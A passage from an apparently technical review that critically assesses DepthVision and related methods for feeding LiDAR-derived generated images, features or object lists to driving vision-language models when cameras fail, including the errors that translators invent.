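But the images could also have corrected ten answers and spoiled four. The net gain would be the same, and the probability would be 0.18. The published totals are consistent with both cases. Both models improved, which is encouraging, but they answered the same questions about the same pictures, so LLaVA's result isn't an independent repetition of Qwen's. A test with several hundred night safety questions would show whether the improvement is real, and it would take little extra work because the images and LiDAR data already exist.

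### Daytime losses with the per-pixel gate

The whole-image gate caused no daytime loss because Kirchner and colleagues did not blend daytime scenes in that version. The identical scores therefore don't show how well the VLMs would perform if the gate misclassified a daytime image.

The per-pixel gate shows what could happen, since it replaces dark areas at any time of day:

| Model and input, daytime | Safety-critical | Counting | Object classification | Average |
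|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, camera only | 54.8 | 86.9 | 94.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, per-pixel gate | 47.6 | 77.4 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6, camera only | 83.0 | 79.9 | 68.4 | 77.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, per-pixel gate | 82.9 | 85.4 | 55.0 | 74.4 |

Qwen lost 31.5 points on object classification, far more than either gate gained on any night-time task. Dark cars, tyres and shadows are common in daylight, and this gate would have replaced many of them with generated pixels. The researchers propose turning the blending off above some brightness.

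Using the whole-image gate for safety questions at night and the per-pixel gate for classification would mean choosing the winner for each task after seeing the scores. With so few questions, some of the wins are probably due to chance.

### Comparisons that would explain the gain

The test compares generated images only with the untouched camera images. If a VLM does better with the generated images, the improvement could come from the LiDAR information, the photographic look, or just the higher brightness. Four more comparisons would narrow down the cause.

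The easiest check is to ask the questions without an image. In DriveBench, the same Qwen model did almost as well on perception questions with a black image as with the original, though LLaVA-NeXT, the family that includes LLaVA-1.6, did much worse with the black image. Questions about the number of hazards may also be easy to guess, because the answer is usually a small number. Without this check, nobody knows how much of Qwen's 53.3 per cent came from the picture.

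A second comparison would give the VLM a brightened version of the dark photograph. This was feasible with the same dataset, since *DarkDriving* (2026) used a low-light enhancement network on night images from nuScenes, though it measured image quality, not the effect on a VLM. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on about 9,400 questions about artificially darkened indoor scenes. They found that enhancement helped at only some levels of darkness and never restored the accuracy the models had in good light.

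Under *DarkQA*'s darkening formula, a scene with a mean brightness of 0.40 drops to about 0.11 when it receives a sixteenth of the light. This is only the second of *DarkQA*'s five levels, but DepthVision's whole-image gate would already discard the photograph completely, although a good camera may have recorded plenty of detail in it.

The third comparison would show the VLM the densified depth image directly, without the translator. Two recent systems suggest that language models can use such data. In *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026), a robot agent based on LLaVA navigated better with depth images than with colour ones in every scenario, partly because the colour version mistook shadows for obstacles. *DRIFT* (2026) connected a language model to the internal features of a driving network. The model's answers scored 63.5 on METEOR, a measure of agreement with reference text, with only LiDAR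 features and 64.4 with only camera features. Both models were trained on this kind of input, so a frozen VLM might do much worse. If the depth image alone produced most of DepthVision's gain, the translator would be hard to justify.

Finally, a conventional LiDAR detector could have answered many of the questions by itself. It outputs 3D boxes, and the correct answers came from the dataset's own 3D boxes. A few lines of code could then count the vehicles within a certain distance, and the VLM could receive the result as a sentence. This would be the hardest comparison for DepthVision to beat on the safety questions, and it matters most to an engineer choosing between the two.

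### Tests with infrared images

Researchers working on infrared images have compared generated images with the raw sensor images, which the LiDAR test did not do. Their method is otherwise similar. A network turns the infrared image into a colour image, and a frozen general-purpose VLM answers questions about it, though the questions are not specific to driving.

In *IF-Bench*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) wrote 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. They gave the models each infrared image together with a generated colour version, because the colour version alone does not show temperature. This improved scores by up to 7 per cent in relative terms.

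In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same questions and also tested the generated image alone. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of their eleven models and the average for all eleven.

| Model | Infrared only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86.2 | 80.7 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.0 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
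| InternVL3.5-2B | 64.9 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Average of eleven | 71.6 | 70.0 | 73.1 |

The two stronger models lost more than five points when the generated image replaced the original infrared image, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer relative of DepthVision's Qwen, barely changed. More capable models can presumably interpret unfamiliar kinds of images well enough that translation loses more information than it adds. If the same holds for LiDAR, DepthVision's results with two 7-billion-parameter models from 2024 may overstate what a current driving model would gain. However, infrared images look much more like photographs than LiDAR projections do, so translation has more to contribute for LiDAR.

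Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, two of the models they were testing, grade all the explanations from 0 to 3 for their use of heat evidence. The average score fell from 1.44 with the infrared image to 0.75 with the generated one. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a colour picture contains no heat data to cite. The models also expressed hardly any more uncertainty after losing the original measurements, which is more worrying.

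Sending both pictures was better on average. DepthVision could similarly give the VLM the dark photograph and the generated image as separate, labeled inputs instead of blending their pixels. This would roughly double the number of image tokens, but the VLM would still receive whatever the camera recorded, such as a lit brake light.

### The unlit car

The first version of the paper prints the full exchange from the simulated motorway scene with an unlit car. The researchers asked Qwen whether any object threatened safety and whether the situation required an immediate response. Given the dark camera image, Qwen described an empty road that required no reaction, though it added general advice about driving in low light. Given the generated image, it reported a car directly in the way and recommended braking.

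Qwen's advice was right, but its stated reason, avoiding "a head-on collision", was probably wrong, because the researchers describe the other vehicle as ahead, not oncoming. The direction the other car was facing makes little difference for braking, but it would matter a great deal for a decision to swerve or overtake.

### Cruise control on a test bench

The later version adds a closed-loop test with a real car on a test bench and simulated sensor data. The test follows the outline of ISO 15622, the international standard for testing adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. In a simulated night, the lead car drove at a constant 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the test car had to settle 10 metres behind it, a gap of one second.

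The test car approached the lead car at closing speeds of 5.5, 7.5, 9 or 10 metres per second. With generated images, it braked smoothly in all four cases and ended up close to the required 10-metre gap. With night camera images, it left its lane before it got near the lead car, so there was no distance control to compare.

The test used YOLOP, a small conventional network for driving scenes, to detect the lead car in the images, and a PID controller (a standard feedback rule that corrects an error according to its size, duration and rate of change) to set the speed. It did not include a language model. Kirchner and colleagues ran the translator, detector and controller together fast enough for this manoeuvre on a computer with a powerful desktop graphics card, and connected them to real vehicle electronics. A 7-billion-parameter VLM in the same loop would add delay, which they did not measure.

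The task is also a strange test of a generated image, because LiDAR measures the distance to the lead car directly. The simulated sensor has 64 beams spread over 74 degrees and records about 25,600 points per scan. If the points are evenly spaced, roughly 80 would land on the back of a car 20 metres away. A program could calculate the distance from those points and pass it to the controller. DepthVision instead turned the points into a picture, in which another network had to find the car. The obvious comparison was cruise control based on LiDAR alone, which would probably have worked at least as well.

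When the failure was losing the lane rather than losing sight of the lead car, the generated images may have had an advantage that wouldn't carry over to a real road. Depth data barely shows painted lines, but the researchers describe the simulated map as simplified, so the translator could have learned where lines usually run from the shape of the road. The paper's first version stated that the generated images preserved lane markings, but the corresponding sentence in the later version mentions only vehicle contours and scene layout. A real car's headlights would also normally light the lane for some tens of metres, so its camera would show the lane better than the simulated one did.

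The paper describes one run of the scenario with each kind of image. Four smooth approaches behind a car moving at constant speed are a reasonable demonstration, but they do not include a lead car that brakes hard, a vehicle that cuts in or a pedestrian.

### Work since DepthVision

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published another test of LiDAR-generated images with a driving VLM or VLA. In January, three of DepthVision's four developers and a colleague proposed treating camera and LiDAR as redundant channels under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, so that one can take over when the other fails (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*). The paper presents the concept without testing it and leaves open how to verify that the channels are independent. That question also applies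 to DepthVision, because its real and generated images pass through the same VLM, so a mistake in the VLM would affect both.

Other recent studies have tested parts of the problem. Gao and colleagues tested Cyclops's generated images with conventional vision models, not VLMs. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested driving VLAs with damaged camera views, but repaired the views using earlier frames from the same camera. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) switched off a robot arm's cameras 30 to 60 per cent of the way through a task and replaced their views with predicted ones. Combined with training for missing cameras, this raised the success rate of both VLAs tested. The predictions were also based on what the cameras had recorded before the failure, so they could not reveal an object that no camera had recorded, such as an unlit car.

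## Generated images compared with direct use of the surviving sensor

A LiDAR that still works could feed the driving model directly, without its data first being turned into an image. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same VLM, but Gao and colleagues compared them on conventional vision models when they tested Cyclops. Generated colour images had a large advantage over direct LiDAR input when the vision model was frozen and almost none when it was retrained.

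### The same laser points in grey and in colour

The segmentation test used SAM 2, a general-purpose network that outlines regions in images and video, without further training. SAM 2 received three versions of each scene: the camera image, the densified LiDAR intensity image, and the colour image that Cyclops generated from the LiDAR image. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all classes. A perfect score is 100.

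| Input to SAM 2 | Bright | Low light | Near darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 76.8 | 63.5 | 31.2 |
| Densified intensity | 35.2 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Generated colour | 65.8 | 65.2 | 64.5 |

The colour image contains almost no measurements that the grey one lacks, so the extra 30 points must come from what the translator learned in training. Grass and asphalt can look alike in an intensity image, but a translator that has learned to distinguish them by texture will colour the grass green. The translator therefore probably does part of the segmentation before SAM 2 runs.

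In low light, at dusk or under street lamps, the camera scored within two points of the generated image, so a gate that switched to the generated image that early would gain very little on this task.

SAM 2 outlines objects but doesn't identify them. Every five frames, the researchers marked three to eight points on each class in the scene, and SAM 2 expanded those marks into regions and tracked them. The score therefore measures how clearly the regions stand out. It is little evidence of whether a VLM, which would get no such marks, could recognise what is on the road. With marks only every ten frames, the near-darkness score fell from 64.5 to 59.3 for colour and from 34.7 to 26.1 for intensity, so the colour images at least depend less on the marks.

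Two segmentation networks designed for LiDAR did far worse than segmentation using generated images, even after retraining on the same scans. FRNet scored 16.8 and RangeViT 5.4, compared with 65.2 for SAM 2 with Cyclops. Both networks are built for regular rows of points, which the robot's Livox sensor doesn't produce, so the result could be very different on a car with a spinning LiDAR. The LiDAR-only networks in the UP-Fuse comparison worked well on nuScenes.

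For lane detection, Gao and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary road images and fine-tuned a separate copy on each kind of input, using about 1,300 labelled images. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Input | Accuracy, bright | Accuracy, near darkness | False lanes, near darkness | Missed lanes, near darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 96.5 | 71.2 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Densified intensity | 96.1 | 93.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
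| Generated colour | 95.8 | 95.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Here the 30-point gap has almost disappeared. Intensity was slightly more accurate in bright scenes, and colour was 1.9 points ahead in near-darkness. Even that lead is uncertain, because the test set has 200 images with at most four lanes each, so the difference in missed lanes is at most 17. Darkness doesn't affect the LiDAR, yet intensity scored 2.8 points lower in the dark scenes than in the bright ones, which suggests that the choice of scenes alone can shift the score by more than the gap between intensity and colour.

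Retraining also required no separate labels in this case, because the three kinds of image line up pixel for pixel and could share one set of lane labels. A company with labelled camera images from daytime drives could reuse those labels to train a LiDAR version of the same network, if the car recorded data from both sensors.

The navigation test again used a frozen model, ViNT, a pretrained network that steers robots from camera images. ViNT predicted five waypoints from either the intensity image or the generated colour image. Its average error against the reference path was 0.60 metres with the intensity image and 0.14 metres with the colour image. At the last waypoint, the errors were 1.03 and 0.25 metres. Gao and colleagues don't report ViNT's error with the real camera image, so it isn't clear how much of the camera's performance the generated image recovered.

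The three tests suggest that generating an image helps most when engineers can't retrain the model that uses it. This isn't established, because the lane test changed both the task and the training, and lane paint is probably the easiest thing on the road to find in an intensity image. Testing a SAM 2 fine-tuned on intensity images would have separated the effect of the task from the effect of the training.

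The setting also limits the results. The robot was slow, the training scenes contained few moving objects, and the five segmentation classes were road, pavement, vegetation, building and lawn. There was no class for vehicles or pedestrians, so a translator could omit every person in the scene with little effect on its score. The near-darkness recordings come from only five drives. Annotators used daytime pictures and LiDAR intensity images to help label the dark frames, which may have slightly favoured the two inputs made from LiDAR.

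### LiDAR features inside a VLM

The most direct alternative is to give the VLM a second encoder for LiDAR. But the VLM has learned to interpret image features, and unfamiliar LiDAR features can disrupt that. To avoid this, LVLDrive, presented by Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Spatial-aware Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, introduces the LiDAR gradually during training.

LVLDrive starts from a driving VLM that already works with cameras. Between its encoders and its language model is a projector, a set of learned queries that collect information from the image and condense it into a fixed number of tokens. LVLDrive lets the same queries collect information from the LiDAR too:

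$$O = W\big(S_I V_I + \tanh(g)\,S_P V_P\big)$$

Here $V_I$ and $V_P$ are the image and LiDAR features, $S_I$ and $S_P$ are the weights each query gives them, and W is a final learned layer. Because g starts at zero, tanh(g) is also zero, and the model initially behaves as if it had no LiDAR. Training then adjusts g. At g = 0.5 the LiDAR term has 46 per cent of its full strength, and at g = 2 it has 96 per cent.

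The table compares versions of the model on nuScenes. The first two score columns show the percentage of planned paths that hit something and the percentage that crossed the edge of the road. The last shows how well the boxes in the model's answers overlap with the real objects, seen from above, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Input and design | Collisions | Road-edge crossings | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
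| Camera only | 0.33 | 3.32 | 0.18 |
| LiDAR only | 0.39 | 3.26 | 0.17 |
| Both, separate projectors | 0.29 | 3.20 | 0.19 |
| Both, shared projector, no g | 0.40 | 3.45 | 0.17 |
| Both, shared projector, a g for each attention head | 0.28 | 2.93 | 0.21 |

Adding LiDAR to the shared projector without g led to more collisions than using the camera alone, so the gradual start matters. The LiDAR-only version is the most relevant to a failed camera, and it seems very encouraging at first because it planned about as well as the camera version.

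However, the planning scores don't measure how much either version perceived. Wei and colleagues also list Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without camera or LiDAR input. Its paths crossed the road edge in 2.93 per cent of cases, the same as the best version in the table, and its collision rate was 0.37 per cent. Box overlap is harder to achieve without perception. On that measure, the LiDAR-only version nearly matched the camera-only one, although both scores are low.

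A model trained on LiDAR alone also differs from one that loses its cameras after training on both. The main experiments don't include a dead camera or a separate night test, and the formula gives some reason for concern. The image weights in $S_I$ always add up to 1, even for a black frame, and g is fixed once training ends, so nothing in this step reduces the camera's influence when it fails. *DrivePI* (2025) describes a different design that merges camera and LiDAR data into one map of features seen from above and converts it into tokens. A failed camera could corrupt this shared map before it reaches the language model.

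Training LVLDrive took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. Because few large datasets pair LiDAR data with text, Wei and colleagues generated training questions from templates and the existing 3D labels in nuScenes. These questions can only be answered with good spatial information. For some of them, the researchers hid an object in the camera image so that the model had to find it with LiDAR. This seems like useful preparation for a dirty lens, though covering one object is much milder than losing the whole view.

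### A thermal encoder in place of false colour

Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thermo-VL* that turning a thermal image into a false-colour photograph can invent visible detail and discard information about heat. Their system instead adds a thermal encoder to Molmo-7B, a general VLM whose camera encoder and language model stay frozen.

For each image patch, Thermo-VL computes

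$$R^{\dagger} = R + \alpha\,\Delta R$$

where R is the original camera feature, ΔR is a correction based mainly on the thermal image, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. Unlike g in LVLDrive, α depends on the current pair of images, so it can differ between a dark patch and a well-lit one. The correction also depends on the question. Removing that link lowered accuracy on questions about both images from 89.0 to 82.3 per cent, the largest drop in their tests of individual components.

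The researchers tested the system on about 15,000 yes-or-no questions, some about the camera image, some about the thermal image and some about both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Camera | Thermal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, unmodified | 88.7 | 81.2 | 75.8 |
| Thermo-VL | 88.7 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unmodified | 83.0 | 86.3 | 76.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3, unmodified | 90.0 | 78.7 | 85.9 |

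Thermo-VL scored 13 points higher than Molmo on paired images, but Molmo handled pairs unusually badly. LLaVA-NeXT came within about three points of Thermo-VL without any thermal training. Thermo-VL may also have benefited from familiar wording, since one GPT-5 model wrote many of its training questions and another drafted the test.

The thermal-only results are the most relevant to a complete camera failure. In those results, the new encoder added only one point, and an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL scored four points higher. The design helps a model combine two working sensors, but there is little sign that it helps with only one. Thushara and colleagues did not test missing or misaligned sensors.

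Their results also lack a false-colour baseline, so they don't show that the encoder beats translation. The infrared tests by Huang and colleagues offer some support for the argument, though the result may not carry over to LiDAR.

### Writing the measurements out as text

A frozen VLM can also receive a detector's findings as text. In *V3LMA*, Lübberstedt, Rivera and colleagues (2025) tested such descriptions on LingoQA, a set of questions about short driving videos from London. For each frame, their software lists each object's class, horizontal position and distance, along with any traffic signs and the colour of any traffic lights.

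V3LMA builds this list from a single camera, using one network to estimate depth and others to find and classify objects, so the list would fail if the camera did. V3LMA is still useful evidence about whether a language model can work from such a list, whichever sensor supplies it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model without video scored 0.286 from the question alone and 0.385 when also given the object list. A VLM of similar size scored 0.399 with the video and no list. A few lines of text were therefore nearly as useful as the video for these questions, although the low scores suggest that neither model understood the scenes especially well.

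The full V3LMA system, which runs a language model and a VLM side by side and merges their internal features without any fine-tuning, scored 0.56. Lübberstedt and colleagues chose this arrangement because they believe a VLM can't handle a long list by itself. They cite Jain and colleagues (2024), who added objects detected by LiDAR to a VLM's prompt and found that the model struggled with it. Yet in V3LMA's baseline test, adding the list raised the VLM's score slightly, from 0.399 to 0.419. Newer models may well handle long prompts better, which would be easy to check.

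A list made from LiDAR would give distances in metres, whereas V3LMA gives only relative distances. The LiDAR list couldn't include the colour of a traffic light, and it would contain only objects the detector recognises, so a mattress on the motorway might be missing or appear as a car. The best argument for a generated image over a list is probably that the image could preserve the mattress's rough shape and leave the VLM to identify it.

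Text can also make a detector's mistakes look certain. In Lübberstedt and colleagues' sample prompt, object 5 is labelled a truck in the first frame, a bus in the second and a truck in the third. Including the detector's confidence on each line would at least give the model some indication of this uncertainty.

### Training with sensors removed

Engineers who are already training a model can prepare it for sensor failures by hiding one sensor at random during training, a method called modality dropout. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) used it with a dropout probability of 0.15 to train a 3D object detector that combines cameras and LiDAR but has no language model.

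With both sensors, the detector scored 74.9 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how reliably it finds objects. The score fell to about 64 without cameras (85.2 per cent of the original) and about 50 without LiDAR (67.3 per cent), so losing the LiDAR was much more harmful. Driving VLMs get most of their information from images, so losing the cameras is likely to harm them more.

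Narayanan and colleagues did not train a version without dropout, so it is unclear how much dropout contributes to this resilience. They also did not train a LiDAR-only version. The score of 64 is higher than the 59.3 scored by CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector from 2021, but a modern one might do better. That concern is realistic because training with missing cameras did not protect the older networks in the UP-Fuse comparison.

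Dropout needs no translator and adds no delay, so it is attractive for a model that already accepts LiDAR. It can't help a camera-only VLM, because hiding the camera would leave the model with no sensor data to learn from. It also prepares a model mainly for missing data. In simulated snow, which degrades both sensors without removing either, MambaFusion scored 65.2, below a rival system's 67.1.

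### Predicting image features without drawing pixels

Generating an image is indirect, because the translator produces pixels that the VLM's vision encoder immediately converts back into lists of numbers. The Latent Imagination Module in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) skips the pixels and predicts the numbers that the vision encoder would normally supply, though it works from text and not from another sensor.

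The module starts with one learned placeholder for each image token the VLM normally receives. Several attention layers add information from the question's text to these placeholders, which then replace the image tokens in the frozen VLM's input. Training adjusts only the module, so that the VLM gives the right answer. The researchers chose not to train the module to match the features of real images because that would have favoured a blurry average, as pixel-by-pixel training does in a translator.

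In an experiment that Kim and colleagues ran before building the module, LLaVA-1.5 answered 88.3 per cent of a set of questions correctly with the original photographs and 72.3 per cent when a written description replaced each photograph. When they generated a new picture from each description, accuracy rose to 84.4 per cent and the calibration error fell from 25.4 to 14.9 percentage points. The new pictures contained no information about the original scene beyond the descriptions, so this VLM evidently made better use of the same facts in visual form. That supports generating an image for a frozen model and suggests that a list of objects may not work as well. However, LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and the questions were not about driving.

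The module took 0.205 seconds per question, including the VLM's answer, compared with 2.52 seconds for generating an image. On 2,017 illustrated science questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.5 per cent with the real images, 48.6 per cent without them, and 56.8 per cent with the module's predicted features. The module also reduced the calibration error without images from 37.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

The module outperformed the real images without ever receiving them, which should arouse suspicion. It had trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, many about science, and probably learned to steer the VLM towards better answers to that kind of question. Blank images and random features did not help in this way, but neither had been trained. A fairer control would be trained features that stay the same for every question.

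In a car, predicting from text wouldn't help find an unlit vehicle, because the question contains no information about whether one is there. The design could be adapted so that the placeholders use LiDAR features, which would avoid the time spent generating pixels and the information lost in converting them back. But this would also remove a useful check, because an engineer can see that a car is missing from a generated picture but not from a few hundred lists of numbers.

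### Retraining costs against translation errors

The approaches differ in what has to be trained, and on what data:

| Approach | Part that needs training | Training data | Reusable with a different VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image (Cyclops) | Densifier and translator | 18,721 LiDAR–camera pairs for the translator | Yes |
| LiDAR features (LVLDrive) | Projector, both sensor encoders, small additions to the language model | Camera and LiDAR data with driving questions | No |
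| Thermal encoder (Thermo-VL) | Part of the encoder, fusion module | 19,500 image pairs, about 54,000 questions | No |
| Object list from LiDAR | LiDAR detector | Labelled 3D boxes | Yes |
| Predicted features (Latent Imagination Module) | The module | 2,000 text questions | No |

The translator's data is the easiest to collect, because a car with both sensors records matching pairs whenever it drives in daylight, and nobody has to write questions or draw bounding boxes. Adding a sensor to a VLM also requires language data, although templates and other language models can now produce much of it. The computing required is modest by industry standards. Thermo-VL took about 34 hours on a single H100 graphics card. But engineers have to repeat the work whenever they change the VLM.

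Using the surviving sensor directly avoids the delay of generating an image and the colours that the translator invents. A manufacturer that already trains its own VLA on cars with LiDAR has little reason to generate an image first. It could add the LiDAR as an input and use modality dropout to prepare the model for camera failures. A team using a closed commercial VLM can't add an encoder, so it can only pass the sensor data as an image, a text list or both.

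Giving the VLM both the generated image and the LiDAR detections seems worth trying first. If the LiDAR detector lists a car 22 metres ahead and the generated image shows an empty lane, the disagreement is a reason for the software to slow the car before the VLM answers.

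## What generated images get wrong

A translator works from two things, the LiDAR data and what it learned in training, and only the first depends on the road ahead. If S is the scene, L the LiDAR data and G an image generated from L alone, then

$$I(S;G) \le I(S;L)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This rule is the data processing inequality, and it holds for every translator, however large. The random noise in a diffusion model doesn't get round it, because the noise has no connection with the road. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, analyse image restoration in the same way: the output depends on the scene only through the measurement. Blending in part of the camera image does add information, so the limit applies only to the generated share.

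### The colour of a traffic light

LiDAR can measure the housing of a traffic light but can't detect which lamp is lit. Suppose red and green lights give identical LiDAR returns, and 60 per cent of the lights in the training photographs were green and the rest red. A model that translates LiDAR into camera images would make the fewest mistakes by always drawing green. It would then be wrong 40 per cent of the time, showing a red light as green in every case, and the wrong lamps would look as definite as the correct ones.

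The two losses used in DepthVision handle this ambiguity differently. For each pixel, the L1 loss is lowest at the median of the possible values. The green lamp is bright in 60 per cent of the photographs and the red lamp is dark in 60 per cent, so an image made from the medians shows a crisp green light. If the photographs were 45 per cent red, 45 per cent green and 10 per cent amber, each lamp would be dark in most of them, and the L1 loss alone would be lowest for a signal with no lamp lit.

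The adversarial loss penalises an unlit signal, because real photographs hardly ever contain one. It also discourages the generator from always drawing green. If it did, every red signal shown to the discriminator would come from a real photograph, so drawing red occasionally would be a good way to fool the discriminator. In theory, a generator with enough randomness learns to draw green 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. But the colour it draws is independent of the actual light, so it is wrong in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of cases.

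| What the translator draws | Wrong colour | Red light shown as green |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 40% | 40% |
| Green or red at random, 60 to 40 | 48% | 24% |
| No lamp lit | 0% | 0% |

The random version makes more mistakes but fewer dangerous ones. An unlit signal might be the safest output, since a driving model could treat it as broken and slow down. However, neither loss favours an unlit signal when 60 per cent of the lights are green.

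The colour of a distant traffic light also hardly affects the L1 loss. At 50 metres, a lamp 20 centimetres wide covers about nine pixels of DepthVision's 512 by 512 image. Generating a red lamp as green, or the reverse, adds less than 0.02 to the loss, even with the L1 loss weighted by 100.

At a real junction, LiDAR may give some evidence of a traffic light's colour. It might show traffic crossing ahead, which makes a red light more likely, and a model that translates LiDAR into camera images could learn that connection. But the model would still have to draw the light in one colour, and the image wouldn't show whether red was 60% or 99% likely.

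Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off. They define inherent uncertainty as the spread of possible scenes that remains once the measurement is known, and show that the errors in perfectly realistic output have at least twice that uncertainty. Suppose the LiDAR data leaves the shade of a wall uncertain, with a variance of 100. Guessing the average shade gives errors with a variance of 100. A realistic translator picks a plausible shade at random, and its choice varies as much as the true shade does, so the error variance is 200, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels.

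The theorem gives a lower limit, and current translators may be well above it. Cyclops beat the older Pix2Pix on both realism and pixel accuracy, so engineers can still improve both at once. The limit also doesn't show where the errors fall, which is important because a wrong lamp could cause a crash, while a wrong asphalt texture might not matter.

### Why translation can still help

Translation can still be useful despite the information limit. The limit implies that an ideal model could do at least as well with the raw LiDAR data as with the generated image, but a frozen model trained on photographs is far from ideal. That is why SAM 2 did much better with Cyclops's colour images than with intensity images from the same laser points.

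Some invented content is also very likely to be right. If the LiDAR measures something shaped like a van, the translator can safely add wheels and windows, which may help a VLM recognise it. But the translator draws the van's colour, which may be a guess, as sharply as the wheels, which are nearly certain.

The input partly determines what the translator has to guess. An intensity image often shows lane paint, but a depth image like DepthVision's barely does, so the translator can only draw the lines where they usually are. This is worst at roadworks, where temporary markings may contradict the shape of the road.

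Intensity also makes road signs easier to find. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) explains that US rules require signs to have retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source, so they usually return far more laser light than their surroundings. But with a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees, laser points are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a sign 75 centimetres wide gets about four points per line, too few to read the number on it. A translator could therefore draw a speed limit sign in the right place with an invented number.

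LiDAR intensity doesn't identify the colour of most objects either. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) tested two LiDARs on targets of eight colours and found that most returned similar intensities, though black returned less. A translator might therefore distinguish a black car from a white one, but would have little basis for choosing between red and blue.

### Where Cyclops fails

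Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in Cyclops. When different materials reflect the laser about equally, the model tends to choose the most common colour in its training data at that reflectance. The researchers expect this to matter little for outlining roads and buildings, but to affect tasks such as recognising traffic lights. If a pedestrian's coat reflects about as much laser light as a hedge, the model could colour it green, and the person might be hard to see against a real hedge.

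One of Cyclops's training losses compares the average and spread of red, green and blue over the whole image. This prevents an overall colour cast, but it doesn't measure which object has which colour. If two equally large vehicles swapped colours, this loss would stay the same, and only the other losses could correct the mistake.

Distant objects return weaker signals and fewer points, and densification leaves some gaps. As a result, Cyclops produces blurred textures and sometimes invents structures, especially around poles, wires and distant pedestrians.

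The generated image can also become unstable when the robot moves or turns quickly, or crosses open ground with few structures. The previous frame is then a poor guide to the current one. Cyclops's test robot never exceeded 1.5 metres per second, so this instability could be much more serious on a car.

Gao and colleagues describe these failures but don't report how many distant pedestrians disappear or how many nonexistent poles appear, which would be useful to know. They suggest estimating the uncertainty of each pixel. This could at least show that the colour of a van is less certain than the colour of grass.

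### Measuring invented content

The closest evidence from driving comes from translation in the opposite direction, from day to night. Engineers use it to turn labelled daytime photographs into training data for night-time object detectors. In *Bridging Day and Night*, Li, Tan and Tan (2026) found that translation models often add tail lights and traffic signals absent from the original scene. They attribute this to the discriminator. Night photographs contain many coloured lights, so a generator can make its output look more like night by adding some.

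A conventional detector was trained on real daytime images plus translated ones, then tested on 3,929 real night images. The table gives average precision, where higher is better.

| Training images | Traffic lights | Average of nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 8.28 | 13.75 |
| Real day, plus night images from one of ten earlier translators | 3.45–6.49 | 10.67–15.08 |
| Real day, plus night images from the new translator | 8.55 | 17.40 |
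| Real night only | 11.93 | 17.86 |

Traffic-light detection was worse with each of the ten earlier translators than with no translated images, even though five of them improved the overall average. An engineer who looked only at the average could have chosen a translator that nearly halved the traffic-light score.

The new translator has a discriminator that also labels each pixel by object type. It penalises anything that looks like a vehicle, signal or other labelled object where the original image has none. A second training loss pushes the internal features of these false objects away from those of real ones. Without these two additions, the traffic-light score was 5.48. Even with them, the score was barely higher than with no translated images.

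These scores measure damage to a detector's training, so they don't show how often a LiDAR-based translator would add a signal that isn't there. DepthVision and Cyclops also train on matching pairs, so their losses penalise a lamp in the wrong place, though only slightly if it is small. A translator trained on daytime scenes probably makes different errors, such as adding lane lines or parked cars where they are common.

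Translation can also remove objects. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) warns that a translated image can look convincingly like night while its pedestrians are distorted, displaced or missing. A missing pedestrian is harder to notice than an extra traffic light, because the image shows plausible road where the pedestrian should be.

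The usual image-quality scores are poor at detecting either kind of error. In *VHA* (2026), Ryou, Ha and colleagues shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height and had six generative models restore them. Then 200 people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated how severe the false, altered or missing content was. PSNR correlated only 0.16 with their ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), and LPIPS, the perceptual measure used for LiGenCam, correlated 0.08.

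Ordinary enlargement, which produces a blurry image without generating new detail, scored better than all six generative models on Ryou and colleagues' measure of false content. It also had by far the worst scores for visual quality. A blurry image may therefore be more faithful to the scene, although a frozen VLM won't necessarily interpret it more accurately.

Their measure uses a VLM to write questions and short answers about both the original and the restored image, then checks how well each answer fits the other image. Questions about the original reveal lost content, and questions about the restored image reveal additions. The combined score correlated at 0.62 with the human ratings, compared with 0.52 and 0.47 for the two sets of questions separately. Researchers could apply the same method to LiDAR-generated images of daytime roads, with questions about vehicles, people and signals.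 The method needs the real photograph for comparison, so it can't check images on a car whose camera has failed.

### Errors that no LiDAR check can catch
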